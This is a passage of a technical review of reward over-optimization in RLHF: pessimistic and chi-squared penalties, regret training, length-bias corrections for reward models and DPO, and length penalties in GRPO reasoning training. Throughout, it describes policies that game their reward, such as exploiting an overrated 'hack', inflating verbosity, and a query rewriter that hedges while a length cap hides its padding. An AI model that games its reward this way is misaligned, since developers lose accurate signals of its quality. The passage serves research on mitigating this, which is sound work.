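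In the earlier example with a plain answer, a better answer and an overrated hack, the KL penalty alone leaves the hack with 99% of the probability at β = 0.5. The combined penalty gives 44% to the plain answer, 48% to the better answer and 8% to the hack. The average true reward is then 1.40, compared with at most 1.31 under the KL penalty alone at any β.

Penalizing the new policy's χ² divergence from the reference policy is a form of pessimism because the divergence limits how inaccurate the reward model can be on the new policy's responses. If the reward model's typical (root-mean-square) error on the reference policy's responses is ε, its average error on the new policy's responses is at most ε × √(1 + χ²). The penalty therefore grows with the error the policy could exploit.

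With n comparisons and a suitable β, this guarantees that the learned policy falls short of any given policy by at most a constant times √(C/n), where C, the measure of coverage, is 1 plus the given policy's χ² divergence from the reference. For a policy that always gives a response the reference writes half the time, C is 2. If the reference writes that response 1% of the time, C is 100, and the same guarantee needs 50 times as many comparisons. DPO's guarantee depends instead on the worst-covered policy that training could choose.

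For example, suppose a safe response is worth 0.5 and makes up half of the reference policy's output. Two risky responses make up 0.5% each, one worth 1 and the other 0, and all other responses are worth 0. Neither risky response appears in the comparisons, so their fitted scores may be reversed. If they are, and β = 0.1, DPO produces the worthless risky response 60% of the time, compared with 3% for χPO. χPO cannot identify the best response without data, but its average true reward is 0.47, close to the safe response's 0.5, while DPO's is 0.20.

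The guarantee assumes that raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, the policy can represent the ideal solution, and the scores have a limited range. The constant in the guarantee grows exponentially with the range of rewards, and the best β depends on quantities that developers do not know. If preferences can be circular, with raters preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, no method can offer the same guarantee.

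Huang, Zhan and colleagues compared the two methods by training a 1-billion-parameter model to summarize posts. The win rates against a baseline were:

| | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.05, one pass through the data | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| β = 0.05, four passes | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| β = 0.005, one pass | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| β = 0.005, four passes | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the standard setting in the first row, the difference is within the noise. χPO mainly helps by making a weak penalty or long training much less damaging.

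### Training against the worst plausible reward

Many reward functions can fit the same comparisons, and developers can train against the least favorable one. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) use a method called PET to make the reward model itself pessimistic. At each step, PET draws up to 64 responses to a prompt, selects the one that the reward model scores highest, and lowers its score relative to a reference response. The reward model must also keep predicting the raters' choices, so its scores fall mainly where the comparisons don't determine them.

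Xu and colleagues then trained 1-billion-parameter policies to summarize posts and measured how often a judge preferred the results to human summaries:

| | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic reward model | 36.0% | 40.8% |

The pessimistic reward model made the KL penalty unnecessary, but its best result was only 0.6 points higher than the ordinary model's. Using the pessimistic model and the KL penalty together overcorrected and did worse than using either alone.

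Pessimism can also enter the policy's objective. Suppose the errors in the scores for one prompt can add up to at most δ points. The worst case for a policy is that its most likely response is overrated by the full δ, so worst-case training maximizes

average score − δ × largest response probability.

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) argue in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this is too pessimistic. The penalty doesn't depend on which response is most likely, so the policy can reduce it by spreading probability even to the lowest-scoring responses. With three responses scoring 2, 1 and 0 and δ = 4, the policy gives each a third of the probability.

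### Minimizing worst-case regret

Wang, Liu and Blanchet propose minimizing the worst-case *regret* instead. Regret is how much less reward the chosen policy gets than the best policy would get under the same reward function. A reward function under which every policy does badly therefore matters less than one under which a different policy would have done much better.

The worst case for regret is that the policy has neglected an underrated response. If response i has score r and probability p, and its true reward is r + δ, the regret is

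r + δ − average score − δ × p.

The policy minimizes the largest such value over all responses. For the three responses with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the ideal policies are:

| | Score 2 | Score 1 | Score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case reward, δ = 2 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Worst-case regret, δ = 2 | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| Worst-case reward, δ = 4 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Worst-case regret, δ = 4 | 58% | 33% | 8% |

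Wang, Liu and Blanchet prove that regret training achieves at least as much true reward as worst-case reward training if the reward model ranks the responses correctly, even if its scores are wrong. The result does not cover a hack that outscores a better answer, because that is a ranking error.

A language model has too many possible responses to compare them all, so the practical algorithm samples a group, as GRPO does, and adds a bonus to their rewards. The bonus is largest for responses that score well but have a low probability. The assumed error δ grows with the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, since the reward model is probably less reliable farther from that point.

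In tests with a 0.5-billion-parameter policy, the highest average gains in score from a separate gold reward model were:

| Method | Peak gain in gold score |
|---|---|
| Worst-case regret | 1.43 |
| GRPO | 1.27 |
| PPO (proximal policy optimization) | 1.20 |
| Ensemble, mean minus variance penalty | 1.00 |
| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 |
| Worst-case reward | 0.79 |

Regret training did not eliminate over-optimization. At its peak, the proxy score had risen by 2.53 and the gold score by 1.43. A simpler version, which gave the whole bonus to one response, reached only 1.17, less than plain GRPO. Wang, Liu and Blanchet also used a stronger reward model, which developers may not have, to set the initial δ and tune the other settings.

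They accept that keeping a policy close to a reference, as a KL penalty does, can be useful, but argue that it also suppresses valuable improvements and obscures what the policy should optimize. Their experiments used KL divergence only to measure drift and set δ, so they do not show that regret training beats a well-tuned KL penalty. A strong KL penalty returns the policy to the reference, but regret training lacks this protection. As δ grows, its ideal policy approaches equal probability for every possible response, including nonsense.

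## Length penalties against verbosity bias in chat models

Reward models share a bias toward long answers, so combining them in an ensemble does not remove it. But developers know the direction of the bias and can offset it directly with a length penalty. Deciding how much of the bias to remove is harder, because some long answers are better.

### From raters to reward model to policy

The bias in the original comparisons is often small. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, studied three datasets. WebGPT contains answers to general questions, with human labels. Stack contains technical answers, with labels based on upvotes. RLCD contains conversations in which a language model wrote deliberately better and worse replies. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on each:

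| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons in which the longer response won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |

Always picking the longer response would have matched the WebGPT labels only slightly more often than chance. Yet among eight responses to the same prompt, the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. Singhal and colleagues found that reward models learned length, an easy feature, at the expense of subtler signs of quality. The models had low confidence on most comparisons, and their confident predictions mostly favored the longer response, even when it was the wrong choice.

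To calculate the last row of the table, the researchers sorted responses into bands 20 tokens wide and compared average rewards before and after training within each band. On WebGPT, the overall reward rose by 0.82 points, but the average gain within bands was only 0.02. Few responses from before and after training fell into the same bands, so the researchers repeated the measurement with a stronger KL penalty, which kept response lengths before and after training closer together. The share of the reward gain not due to length was still only 15.1%. The higher share on Stack may partly reflect a length limit, which the model's answers nearly reached before training.

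Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that considered only length:

reward = 1 − |length/target − 1|.

In comparisons judged by language models, the length-trained policies beat the starting model 56%, 59% and 64% of the time on the three datasets. Policies trained with real reward models won 58%, 58% and 63%. Any length bias in the judges cannot fully explain these results, because the longest of eight responses from the starting model won only 48% of the time on WebGPT, despite being longer than the length-trained policy's responses. Without a KL penalty, the length-trained policy's win rate fell from 56% to 53% on WebGPT and from 64% to 51% on RLCD. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetition, so the policy had to reach the target length by adding description.

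### Subtracting a multiple of length

The simplest correction is

corrected reward = reward − α × number of tokens,

where α sets the strength of the penalty. Singhal and colleagues tried a version that scaled the penalty to the spread of rewards in recent batches. On RLCD, it cut the average response from 94 tokens to 72, but the judges preferred the ordinary policy's answers 56% of the time. On WebGPT and Stack, training failed because the reward did not rise. If a reward model scores little besides length, a policy has little left to learn once a penalty cancels the length.

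A fixed α can also become wrong during training. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) point out in *ODIN* that the relationship between reward and length changes as the policy's responses change, so they tuned α by trial and error. They judged each setting by the quality it achieved at a given average length, because their judge, GPT-4, also favored long answers. By this measure, training with the penalty did better than ordinary training. But the penalty can have side effects, such as the overconfidence that Lamparth and colleagues observed.

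### A length score that developers discard

Chen and colleagues proposed separating length from quality while training the reward model. Their method, ODIN, gives the model two output scores, Q for quality and L for length. Training adjusts the sum Q + L to predict the raters' choices, and also minimizes

|correlation of Q with length| − correlation of L with length.

This quantity reaches its minimum of −1 when Q is uncorrelated with length and L is perfectly correlated with it. Another term keeps the two scores from relying on the same internal features. During reinforcement learning, developers discard L and use only Q.

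The researchers trained ODIN on about 22,000 comparisons. The raters had chosen the longer response in 66% of the test comparisons:

| Agreement with raters | Ordinary reward model | ODIN |
|---|---|---|
| All comparisons | 70.1% | 69.2% |
| Raters chose the longer response | 86.8% | 82.4% |
| Raters chose the shorter response | 39.3% | 45.4% |

The correlation between ODIN's quality score, Q, and length was only −0.03, and overall accuracy fell by less than a point. But when raters chose the shorter response, ODIN still scored the longer one higher more than half the time. Removing the average correlation did not make the model as accurate on these comparisons as on those where raters chose the longer response. Policies trained with ODIN did improve, and at similar lengths, eight college students preferred their responses to those from policies trained with an ordinary reward model and a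 length penalty.

### A length term in direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) has no separate reward model to correct, so Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, add a length term to DPO's own score, β × log z, where z is again the ratio of new to reference probability. During training, the score becomes

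β × log z + α × number of tokens.

The plus sign may look wrong for a penalty, but the added term gives length the credit for part of the raters' choices. Suppose α is 0.01 and raters chose a response that is 100 tokens longer than the other. The length term alone contributes 1 point, which already predicts the choice with a probability of 73%, so the policy needs to change less. If raters chose the shorter response, the starting prediction is only 27% and training changes the policy more. Solving for the ideal policy gives

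new probability = reference probability × exp((reward − α × tokens)/β) ÷ Z,

which is the same policy that reinforcement learning would aim for with an ordinary length penalty.

Park and colleagues tested a length penalty for DPO on 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia models. In their dialogue data, the preferred responses averaged 80 tokens and the rejected ones 76, but ordinary DPO produced answers about twice as long as either. Raising β, which keeps the policy closer to the reference policy, shortened the answers but also held back other improvements. Policies with a low β and a length penalty had win rates close to 20% higher in dialogue and 15% higher in summarization than a high-β policy of the same average length. They had also moved further from the reference policy, so the length penalty left them free to change in ways other than length.

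The length term also kept training useful for longer. In one dialogue run, ordinary DPO reached its best win rate within the first tenth of a pass through the data, when its answers had nearly doubled in length. With the length term, the win rate kept improving for two passes and ended higher, with answers almost half as long. GPT-4, which tends to favor longer answers, judged both runs, so its bias worked against the shorter answers.

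DPO's scores had little or no correlation with length on the training data, so checking them there would not have revealed the length bias. On responses that the trained policies wrote, length explained 30–46% of the variation in scores, even for models trained with the length penalty. The penalty limited how far the policies exploited this bias but did not eliminate it.

### Calibrating scores against length

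A flat penalty assumes that every extra token adds the same undeserved credit. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, instead estimate how the average score changes with length. For each length, they fit a line through the scores of responses of similar length, giving more weight to the closest ones and less to outliers. The fitted value, m(length), is the score that a typical response of that length receives. The corrected difference between responses A and B is

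score of A − score of B − [m(length of A) − m(length of B)].

Suppose a long response A scores 2.2 and a short response B scores 1.6. If typical responses of those lengths score 1.9 and 1.0, the corrected difference is 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3, so B ranks higher. Because the fitted curve can bend, this method can also correct a reward model's length bias when it gets steeper beyond 300 tokens.

The method needs no new labels or retraining, and it processed 300,000 responses in 30 seconds on one processor. Across 33 reward models, it raised scores on RewardBench, a standard accuracy test, by an average of 3.11 points. Unlike a fixed penalty, the correction adapted to each model's bias, changing strongly biased models more and barely changing the others.

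The correction relies on the strong assumption that the true quality of responses, averaged over the dataset, is the same at every length. If longer responses in the dataset are better on average, the curve includes credit they deserve, and the correction removes it. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) re-tested the method and found that a curve fitted across all prompts can also be wrong for individual prompts.

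### Removing a length direction inside the reward model

Fein and colleagues correct the reward model's internal representation instead of its scores. Before a reward model produces a score, it represents the response as a long list of numbers, h. The researchers took correct solutions to school mathematics problems and had a language model rewrite them at greater length. They averaged h over the long versions and over the concise ones, subtracted the second average from the first, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction, p, that separates long answers from concise ones. The correction removes the part of h that lies along p:

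corrected h = h − (p · h) × p.

To test the correction, they asked how often each reward model scored a correct solution above an incorrect one. The incorrect solutions averaged 184 words, the concise correct ones 171 and the long correct ones 477. Longer wording does not make a correct solution wrong, so accuracy should be about the same for both versions:

| Reward model | Concise, before | Concise, after | Long, before | Long, after |
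|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllenAI Llama, 8B | 81.2% | 81.9% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork Qwen, 8B | 84.9% | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Skywork Qwen, 0.6B | 79.3% | 78.9% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork Llama, 8B | 75.2% | 75.3% | 67.7% | 69.8% |
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 45.8% | 83.7% | 46.6% |

The correction lowered the accuracy of DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, from 83.7% to 46.6% on long solutions because the model had selected them for their length. It was already at chance on concise solutions, so it could not distinguish correct mathematics from incorrect even before the correction.

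The other four models too often preferred concise wrong answers to long correct ones, because their developers had trained them on data chosen to discourage verbosity. A length penalty would have made this overcorrection worse. Removing the direction helped because it weakens the influence of length whether the model favors long answers or short ones. Developers therefore do not need to know in advance which bias a model has, but they do need examples that differ mainly in length.

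On RewardBench 2, a broader test, average accuracy fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. In a practical test, where the reward models picked the best of 64 solutions to each mathematics problem, average accuracy rose only slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%. Nearly all of this gain came from DeBERTa, which improved from 32.8% to 36.4%, while no other model changed by more than 0.2 points.

A single direction doesn't always capture the whole bias. After Fein and colleagues removed one direction from the AllenAI model, a simple classifier could hardly tell long answers from concise ones. In the smallest Skywork model, the classifier still ranked a random long answer and a random concise one correctly 77% of the time. The direction also depends on the examples used to find it, so the researchers calculated a new one for open-ended chat prompts.

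### Length-controlled evaluation

Judges that favor long answers distort evaluations as well as training. AlpacaEval, a widely used benchmark, asks a language model to compare a chat model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. Developers could raise their model's win rate just by making its answers longer. Dubois and colleagues introduced a correction for length in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024).

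The method fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from the model, the instruction and the difference in length between the two answers. It then recalculates each prediction as if the answers were equally long, and averages the results to get a length-controlled win rate. For example, if the model and instruction terms add up to 0.3 for one instruction and the length term adds 0.5, the predicted chance of winning is 69% with the length term and 57% without it.

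According to *RainbowPO* (2024), this raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's, which is based on human votes, from 0.93 to 0.98. The agreement is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out a shared bias, because human voters may also favor long answers.

The adjustment assumes that the effect of length can be separated from the effects of the model and the instruction. Fein and colleagues point out that the benchmark estimates this effect across all its instructions, so the adjustment may be wrong for a particular prompt. Like a flat penalty, it can also remove credit for useful content that takes more words.

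Huang, Qiu and colleagues found that training with length-calibrated rewards improved length-controlled win rates for all four combinations of policy and reward model they tried. But their calibration and the benchmark both treat the average effect of length on scores as undeserved, so both could wrongly discount longer answers that are better.

### When length is part of quality

The main objection to all these corrections is that raters sometimes prefer a longer answer for good reason. Bu and colleagues contrast two kinds of question. Someone who asks for an explanation suitable for a five-year-old usually wants detail, while someone who asks what makes garlic spicy wants a direct answer. Their reward model starts with separate quality and length scores, as ODIN does, but keeps both:

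reward = quality score + w(prompt) × length score.

A small additional output reads the prompt and sets the weight w. To see where each method made mistakes, Bu and colleagues divided the test comparisons into "length-sensitive" and "length-neutral" groups:

| | Errors, length-sensitive | Errors, length-neutral | Average tokens after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 19.5% | 64.2% | 261 |
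| Balanced training data | 44.3% | 37.2% | 125 |
| ODIN | 45.1% | 39.1% | 206 |
| Weight depends on prompt | 30.5% | 46.6% | 228 |

The two uniform corrections mostly replaced one kind of error with another, and the policies showed the same pattern. Against the uncorrected policy, the ODIN policy won 30% of length-neutral comparisons and lost 22%, but it won 26% of length-sensitive comparisons and lost 40%. The policy with the prompt-dependent weight won more often than it lost in both groups.

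Bu and colleagues assigned comparisons to the groups by the relative lengths of the chosen and rejected responses. Length is only a rough guide to why raters chose as they did, since a longer response may have won because it was more accurate. The evidence that w identifies the right prompts is therefore weaker than the evidence that uniform corrections go too far. Bu and colleagues also report that policies exploit length with only some models and datasets, so developers should check for the problem before correcting it.

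In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) instead train a second model to recognize verbosity. They work with process reward models, which score each step of a mathematical solution. The scores rose when they lengthened steps by repeating or rewording them. Because the reasoning stayed the same, this is more direct evidence of bias than a correlation between length and score.

CoLD combines the learned estimate with an ordinary length penalty:

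corrected score = r × s − c × s − α × length,

where r is the original score, s is the estimator's output between 0 and 1, and c and α are fixed strengths. Random noise in the estimator's input makes the content harder to read, so the estimator relies more on surface features. Training pushes s toward a strong correlation with length and r toward none. The idea is that r × s contains both real quality and the effect of verbosity, and c × s approximates the part due to verbosity alone.

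When the process reward model chose among 16 solutions from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, CoLD raised average accuracy on two mathematics tests from 57.9% to 61.5% and made the chosen solutions 41% shorter. A length penalty alone reached 58.2% and made them 10% shorter. Bu and colleagues' prompt-dependent method reached 57.6%, slightly worse than no correction. That method was designed for chat, where the right length varies from question to question. The objection that length can be part of quality is weaker in mathematics, because rewording a step doesn't make it more correct.

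### A length cap that hid verbosity

Developers often limit length with a cap, which stops generation after a fixed number of tokens but does not necessarily discourage the policy from writing long responses. *CoRe* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a TikTok system that rewrites search queries. When someone watches a video and then searches, a 7-billion-parameter language model uses the video to make the query more specific. The reward comes from the search engine's relevance model, and is high if the rewritten query is a better match for videos that users clicked on than for videos they ignored.

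The cap was 30 tokens. During a pilot, the reward improved week after week, but the rewrites grew longer and more of them hit the cap. Wen and colleagues found two causes. The policy had learned to hedge by listing several things the user might have meant. This raised the reward because the relevance model gave some credit for matching words, and clicked videos tended to cover more of the possible meanings than ignored ones. The relevance model also scored only the first 30 tokens, so a rewrite cut off by the cap could score as well as one that ended naturally, which hid how far the hedging had gone.

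The team kept the cap and added a penalty with two parts:

reward × min(25/length, 1)^0.05 × 0.98^c,

where c is 1 if the cap cut off the rewrite and 0 otherwise. The first factor discourages hedging within the cap, and the second penalizes running into it. Both are mild. A rewrite of 30 tokens loses 0.9% of its reward for length and another 2% if the cap cut it off. But training compares 30 rewrites of the same query and learns from the two best and the two worst, so a small penalty can matter when their rewards are close.

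Wen and colleagues trained two models on the same week of data, one with the penalty and one without, and tested both on the following week:

| | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average tokens | 27.6 | 22.9 |
| Rewrites cut off by the cap | 82% | 38% |
| Relevance to clicked videos | 0.374 | 0.394 |
| Overall reward | 1.334 | 1.352 |

Part of the rise in overall reward follows automatically from shorter rewrites, because that reward includes the penalty. The relevance score, which excludes the penalty, also rose by 5%, which suggests that the hedging had made the policy's rewrites somewhat less relevant.

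The team also stopped judging new models by reward alone. Each week's model now replaces the old one only if its reward measures improve and its average length, cutoff rate and two measures of its word probabilities stay within set limits. Over five months, this check rejected 4 of 20 models, 3 of them only because they broke those limits.

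## Length penalties on step-by-step reasoning

Chat answers get longer during training because reward models overrate length. Verifiable rewards lack this bias, since a correct answer earns the same reward whether it takes 200 tokens or 20,000. But models trained on them also write longer and longer reasoning. Some of the added length helps them solve problems, and some is a side effect of the training algorithm.

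### Useful length and artificial length

Longer reasoning gives a model room to check a result or try another method. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to reason for a requested number of tokens, and each doubling of the length raised its accuracy on mathematics by roughly the same amount. Rewarding correct answers should therefore lengthen reasoning, at least until the gains run out.

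When DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, its responses grew steadily longer as its accuracy rose. Many researchers took the growth as a sign that the model was learning to reflect on its work. But *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's base model already wrote words such as "wait" and "aha" before any reinforcement learning. Although R1-Zero reflected more often, this did not necessarily make its answers more accurate. Liu, Chen and colleagues, who wrote the paper, also found that GRPO, the algorithm used to train R1-Zero, lengthens wrong answers for a reason unrelated to reasoning.

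### How GRPO favors long wrong answers

GRPO samples a group of responses to each question. Each response gets an *advantage*, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes the tokens of a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The weight on each token is

advantage ÷ number of tokens in the response.

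A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the division weakens the push on the whole response by the same factor.

Suppose a group contains a correct and a wrong answer of 100 tokens, and a correct and a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens. Correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, so the average is 0.5. Each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.5, ignoring the standard deviation, which scales all four equally. Dividing by length gives each token a weight of −0.005 in the short wrong answer and −0.0005 in the long one. Training discourages the long wrong answer only a tenth as strongly, so a growing share of the remaining wrong answers are long. Among correct answers, the bias favors the short one, which gets ten times as much encouragement.

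The net effect depends on how often the model is wrong. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) points out that hard training questions produce more wrong answers, which pushes the model toward longer responses overall until it can solve most of those questions. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) describes GRPO's bias toward shorter responses when it trains only on correct answers and toward longer ones when it trains only on wrong answers.

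A gap in length between wrong and correct answers is weak evidence of the bias, because hard questions call for more reasoning and also produce more errors. Changes in length during training are more informative. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, responses kept getting longer even as reward improved more slowly. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) likewise argues that much of the growth others interpret as learning to reason comes from disproportionately long wrong answers.

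### Removing the division or adding a penalty

Liu and colleagues fixed the cause with a version called Dr. GRPO, which divides by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens, instead of by each response's own length. It also drops the division by the standard deviation, which had given extra weight to questions that the model almost always got right or wrong. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics, responses still got longer as the reward rose, but they did not keep growing as they had under GRPO. On test questions, wrong answers were much shorter than under GRPO, and accuracy was about the same.

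Developers could instead keep GRPO's division and subtract a length penalty from the reward. In the example, a penalty of 0.91 points per 1,000 tokens is just enough to discourage both wrong answers equally. The weights per token, in thousandths, are:

| | Correct, 100 tokens | Correct, 1,000 tokens | Wrong, 100 tokens | Wrong, 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +5 | +0.5 | −5 | −0.5 |
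| Division by a constant (1,000) | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| GRPO with length penalty | +9.1 | +0.09 | −0.9 | −0.9 |

The original bias favors long answers among wrong ones and short answers among correct ones. The penalty always favors short answers, so it corrects the first bias but worsens the second. With the penalty, the short correct answer gets 100 times as much encouragement as the long correct one.

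The formula for PPO, the older algorithm that GRPO simplifies, does not divide by length, but Liu and colleagues found the same flaw in all five popular open-source PPO programs they checked. They suspect that programmers carried the division over from pretraining, where it is harmless because every text fills a context of the same length.

*DAPO* (2025), a report by ByteDance and Tsinghua University on training a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, describes a similar fix. It divides the summed loss by the total number of tokens in the group, so every token counts equally. Under GRPO's rule, very long responses full of gibberish and repetition were penalized too little, and both response length and randomness grew to unhealthy levels.

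Correcting the length bias may lower performance. *VL Norm* (2025) compares the three rules on mathematics and a number puzzle, using models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The average score was 0.680 with GRPO's division by length, 0.672 with DAPO's rule and 0.662 with Dr. GRPO's. Long responses give noisier updates, and dividing by length reduces their influence. Accepting some bias to reduce noise can improve results, as in statistical shrinkage, although the differences here are small.

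### A soft penalty near the length limit

A response that reaches the length cap in training has usually not given a final answer, so the check marks it wrong even if the reasoning was sound. The DAPO team first tried ignoring these responses, then replaced the sudden failure with a gradual penalty:

- up to 16,384 tokens: 0
- from 16,384 to 20,480 tokens: (16,384 − length)/4,096
- beyond that: −1

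The program adds the length penalty to a reward of 1 for a correct answer or −1 for a wrong one. A correct answer of 18,432 tokens, halfway through the interval over which the penalty grows, therefore earns 0.5. A correct answer at the limit earns 0, which is still better than the −1 for a short wrong answer. The penalty has no effect below 16,384 tokens, so it does little to shorten ordinary reasoning.

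*DAPO* reports accuracy on the 2024 AIME as the team added techniques one at a time. Ignoring cut-off responses raised accuracy from 30% to 36%. Another change then raised it to 38%, the soft penalty to 41%, and counting tokens equally to 42%. Each technique's gain might have been different if the team had added them in another order.

In a smaller test, however, *VL Norm* found neither technique effective with a 3-billion-parameter model on the number puzzle. Ignoring cut-off responses produced the longest responses, probably because exceeding the limit was then not penalized. The soft penalty produced the shortest, which limited the model's exploration and its performance. The soft penalty is still used. *ReSPO* (2026) applies a version that starts at 4,096 tokens and reaches −1 at 8,192, so it covers half of the permitted range.

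### Penalizing every answer or only correct ones

Developers who want cheaper reasoning need a penalty that applies to ordinary lengths as well. The simplest is

reward = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) − λ × length.

*Thinking Fast and Right* (2025) warns that a large λ can make the model collapse into very short wrong answers, while a small one may hardly shorten anything. The right value also differs between questions. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and λ, the penalty per token, is 0.0001. On an easy question, a model that succeeds 95% of the time using 1,000 tokens earns 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85 on average. On a hard question, a model that succeeds 30% of the time using 4,000 tokens earns 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1. Giving up at once would earn more, about 0, so training favors it.

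*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends multiplying the reward by a discount factor for each token instead. With a factor of 0.9999, a correct answer after 4,000 tokens earns 0.67, so an attempt at the hard question earns 0.20 on average and is worth making. But a correct answer after 40,000 tokens earns only 0.02, and the model may not learn that such long solutions are worthwhile.

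Another solution is to penalize only correct answers. In a 2025 method by Arora and Zanette, which Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, compared with others, the reward for a correct answer is

1 − α × σ(z),

where z is how many standard deviations the answer's length lies above the average for correct answers to the same question, and σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. Wrong answers earn 0. With α = 0.4, a correct answer earns 0.71 if it is one standard deviation longer than average and 0.89 if it is one standard deviation shorter. Any correct answer earns more than any wrong one, so the model gains nothing by giving up.

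Training can still sacrifice accuracy, though. If the longer approach succeeds 80% of the time and the shorter one 70%, their average rewards are 0.57 and 0.62, so training favors the less accurate approach. Penalizing only correct answers also doesn't discourage long wrong ones.

Kimi Team (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, ranked responses to the same question by length and treated wrong answers differently. A correct answer receives

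0.5 − (length − shortest) ÷ (longest − shortest),

and a wrong answer receives the same amount or 0, whichever is lower. The result, multiplied by a weight, is added to the ordinary reward. If the responses range from 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, a correct answer receives +0.5 at 1,000 tokens, 0 at 3,000 and −0.5 at 5,000. A wrong answer receives 0 at 1,000 tokens and −0.5 at 5,000, so a wrong answer never earns a bonus for being short. However, only relative length matters. If the responses range from 1,000 to 1,010 tokens, the longest still loses a full point relative to the shortest.

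### Adjusting the penalty to the question

Several methods try to avoid penalizing necessary reasoning on hard questions. Adaptive length penalty (ALP), another method that Nohara and colleagues tested, subtracts β × response length × the model's success rate on the question from the reward, so the penalty grows as the model gets better at a question. With β = 0.00005, a 4,000-token response loses 0.18 points on a question that the model solves 90% of the time, but only 0.02 on one that it solves 10% of the time.

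*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) sets the target length for each question at the median length of its correct answers. A response 50% longer than the target gets a penalty of λ/2, which the method applies mainly to the reasoning steps that contribute least to the solution.

Even a length penalty applied only to correct answers can treat them unfairly, because GRPO compares each answer's reward with the group average. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) calls this problem dilution of the length baseline. Suppose two correct answers have penalties of 0.1 and 0.4, and two wrong answers have none. The average penalty is 0.125, so the shorter correct answer gains only 0.025 while the longer one loses 0.275. If the correct answers were compared only with each other, the shorter would gain 0.15 and the longer would lose 0.15. The more wrong answers a group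 contains, the more the length penalty weakens the reward for being correct.

### Training toward a requested length

Aggarwal and Welleck let the user choose the length. They added an instruction such as "Think for 1,000 tokens" to each question and used the reward

(1 if correct, otherwise 0) − 0.0003 × |requested length − actual length|.

A correct answer that is 1,000 tokens too long or too short earns 0.7. In a second stage, the request became a maximum, and a correct answer earned

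0.5 + α × (maximum − actual length), kept between 0 and 1.

If α is again 0.0003, a correct answer 1,000 tokens over the maximum earns 0.2, and one 1,000 tokens under it earns 0.8. Wrong answers earn nothing, so a correct answer slightly over the maximum earns more than a wrong answer within it.

On mathematics, the average length was within about 3% of the requested length, but in other subjects it was off by 20–40%. The model given exact lengths was about 1% less accurate than one trained without length requests under the same 4,000-token limit. Most of the loss was on AIME, where hard problems benefit from very long reasoning. The model given maximum lengths lost no accuracy and often used as little as half the tokens of the exact-length model, because it could stop early on easy problems.

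Training a model to a token budget also worked much better than enforcing one after training. At 512 and 1,024 tokens, both models were 20–25 percentage points more accurate than one whose length was controlled as it wrote, often by cutting its reasoning off partway.

The Korean company NAVER used both penalties to train a commercial model. According to the *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), NAVER trained the model for about 300 steps with exact target lengths and then for about 100 steps with maximum lengths, using budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

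### When to start and how strong to make it

A length penalty can do harm if it starts before the model has learned to solve the problems. Kimi Team found that the penalty slowed early training, so they first trained without it and then added it at a constant strength. To produce a model that uses fewer tokens, they ran a separate phase after ordinary training to shorten its responses.

Other methods make the penalty depend on accuracy instead of a schedule. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes ASRR, which penalizes length only once the model reaches a target accuracy. Another method, Short-RL, penalizes only correct answers and turns the penalty off if accuracy on the current batch falls. Light-R1 limits the reward for shortening so that length does not collapse early in training.

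The strength of the penalty can also adjust automatically. *LEASH* (2026) raises the penalty when responses exceed a target length set by the developers and lowers it when they fall short, much as an adaptive β keeps a policy near a target divergence. It cut average reasoning length by 60% in two small models, and their performance remained competitive.

### Accuracy against token count

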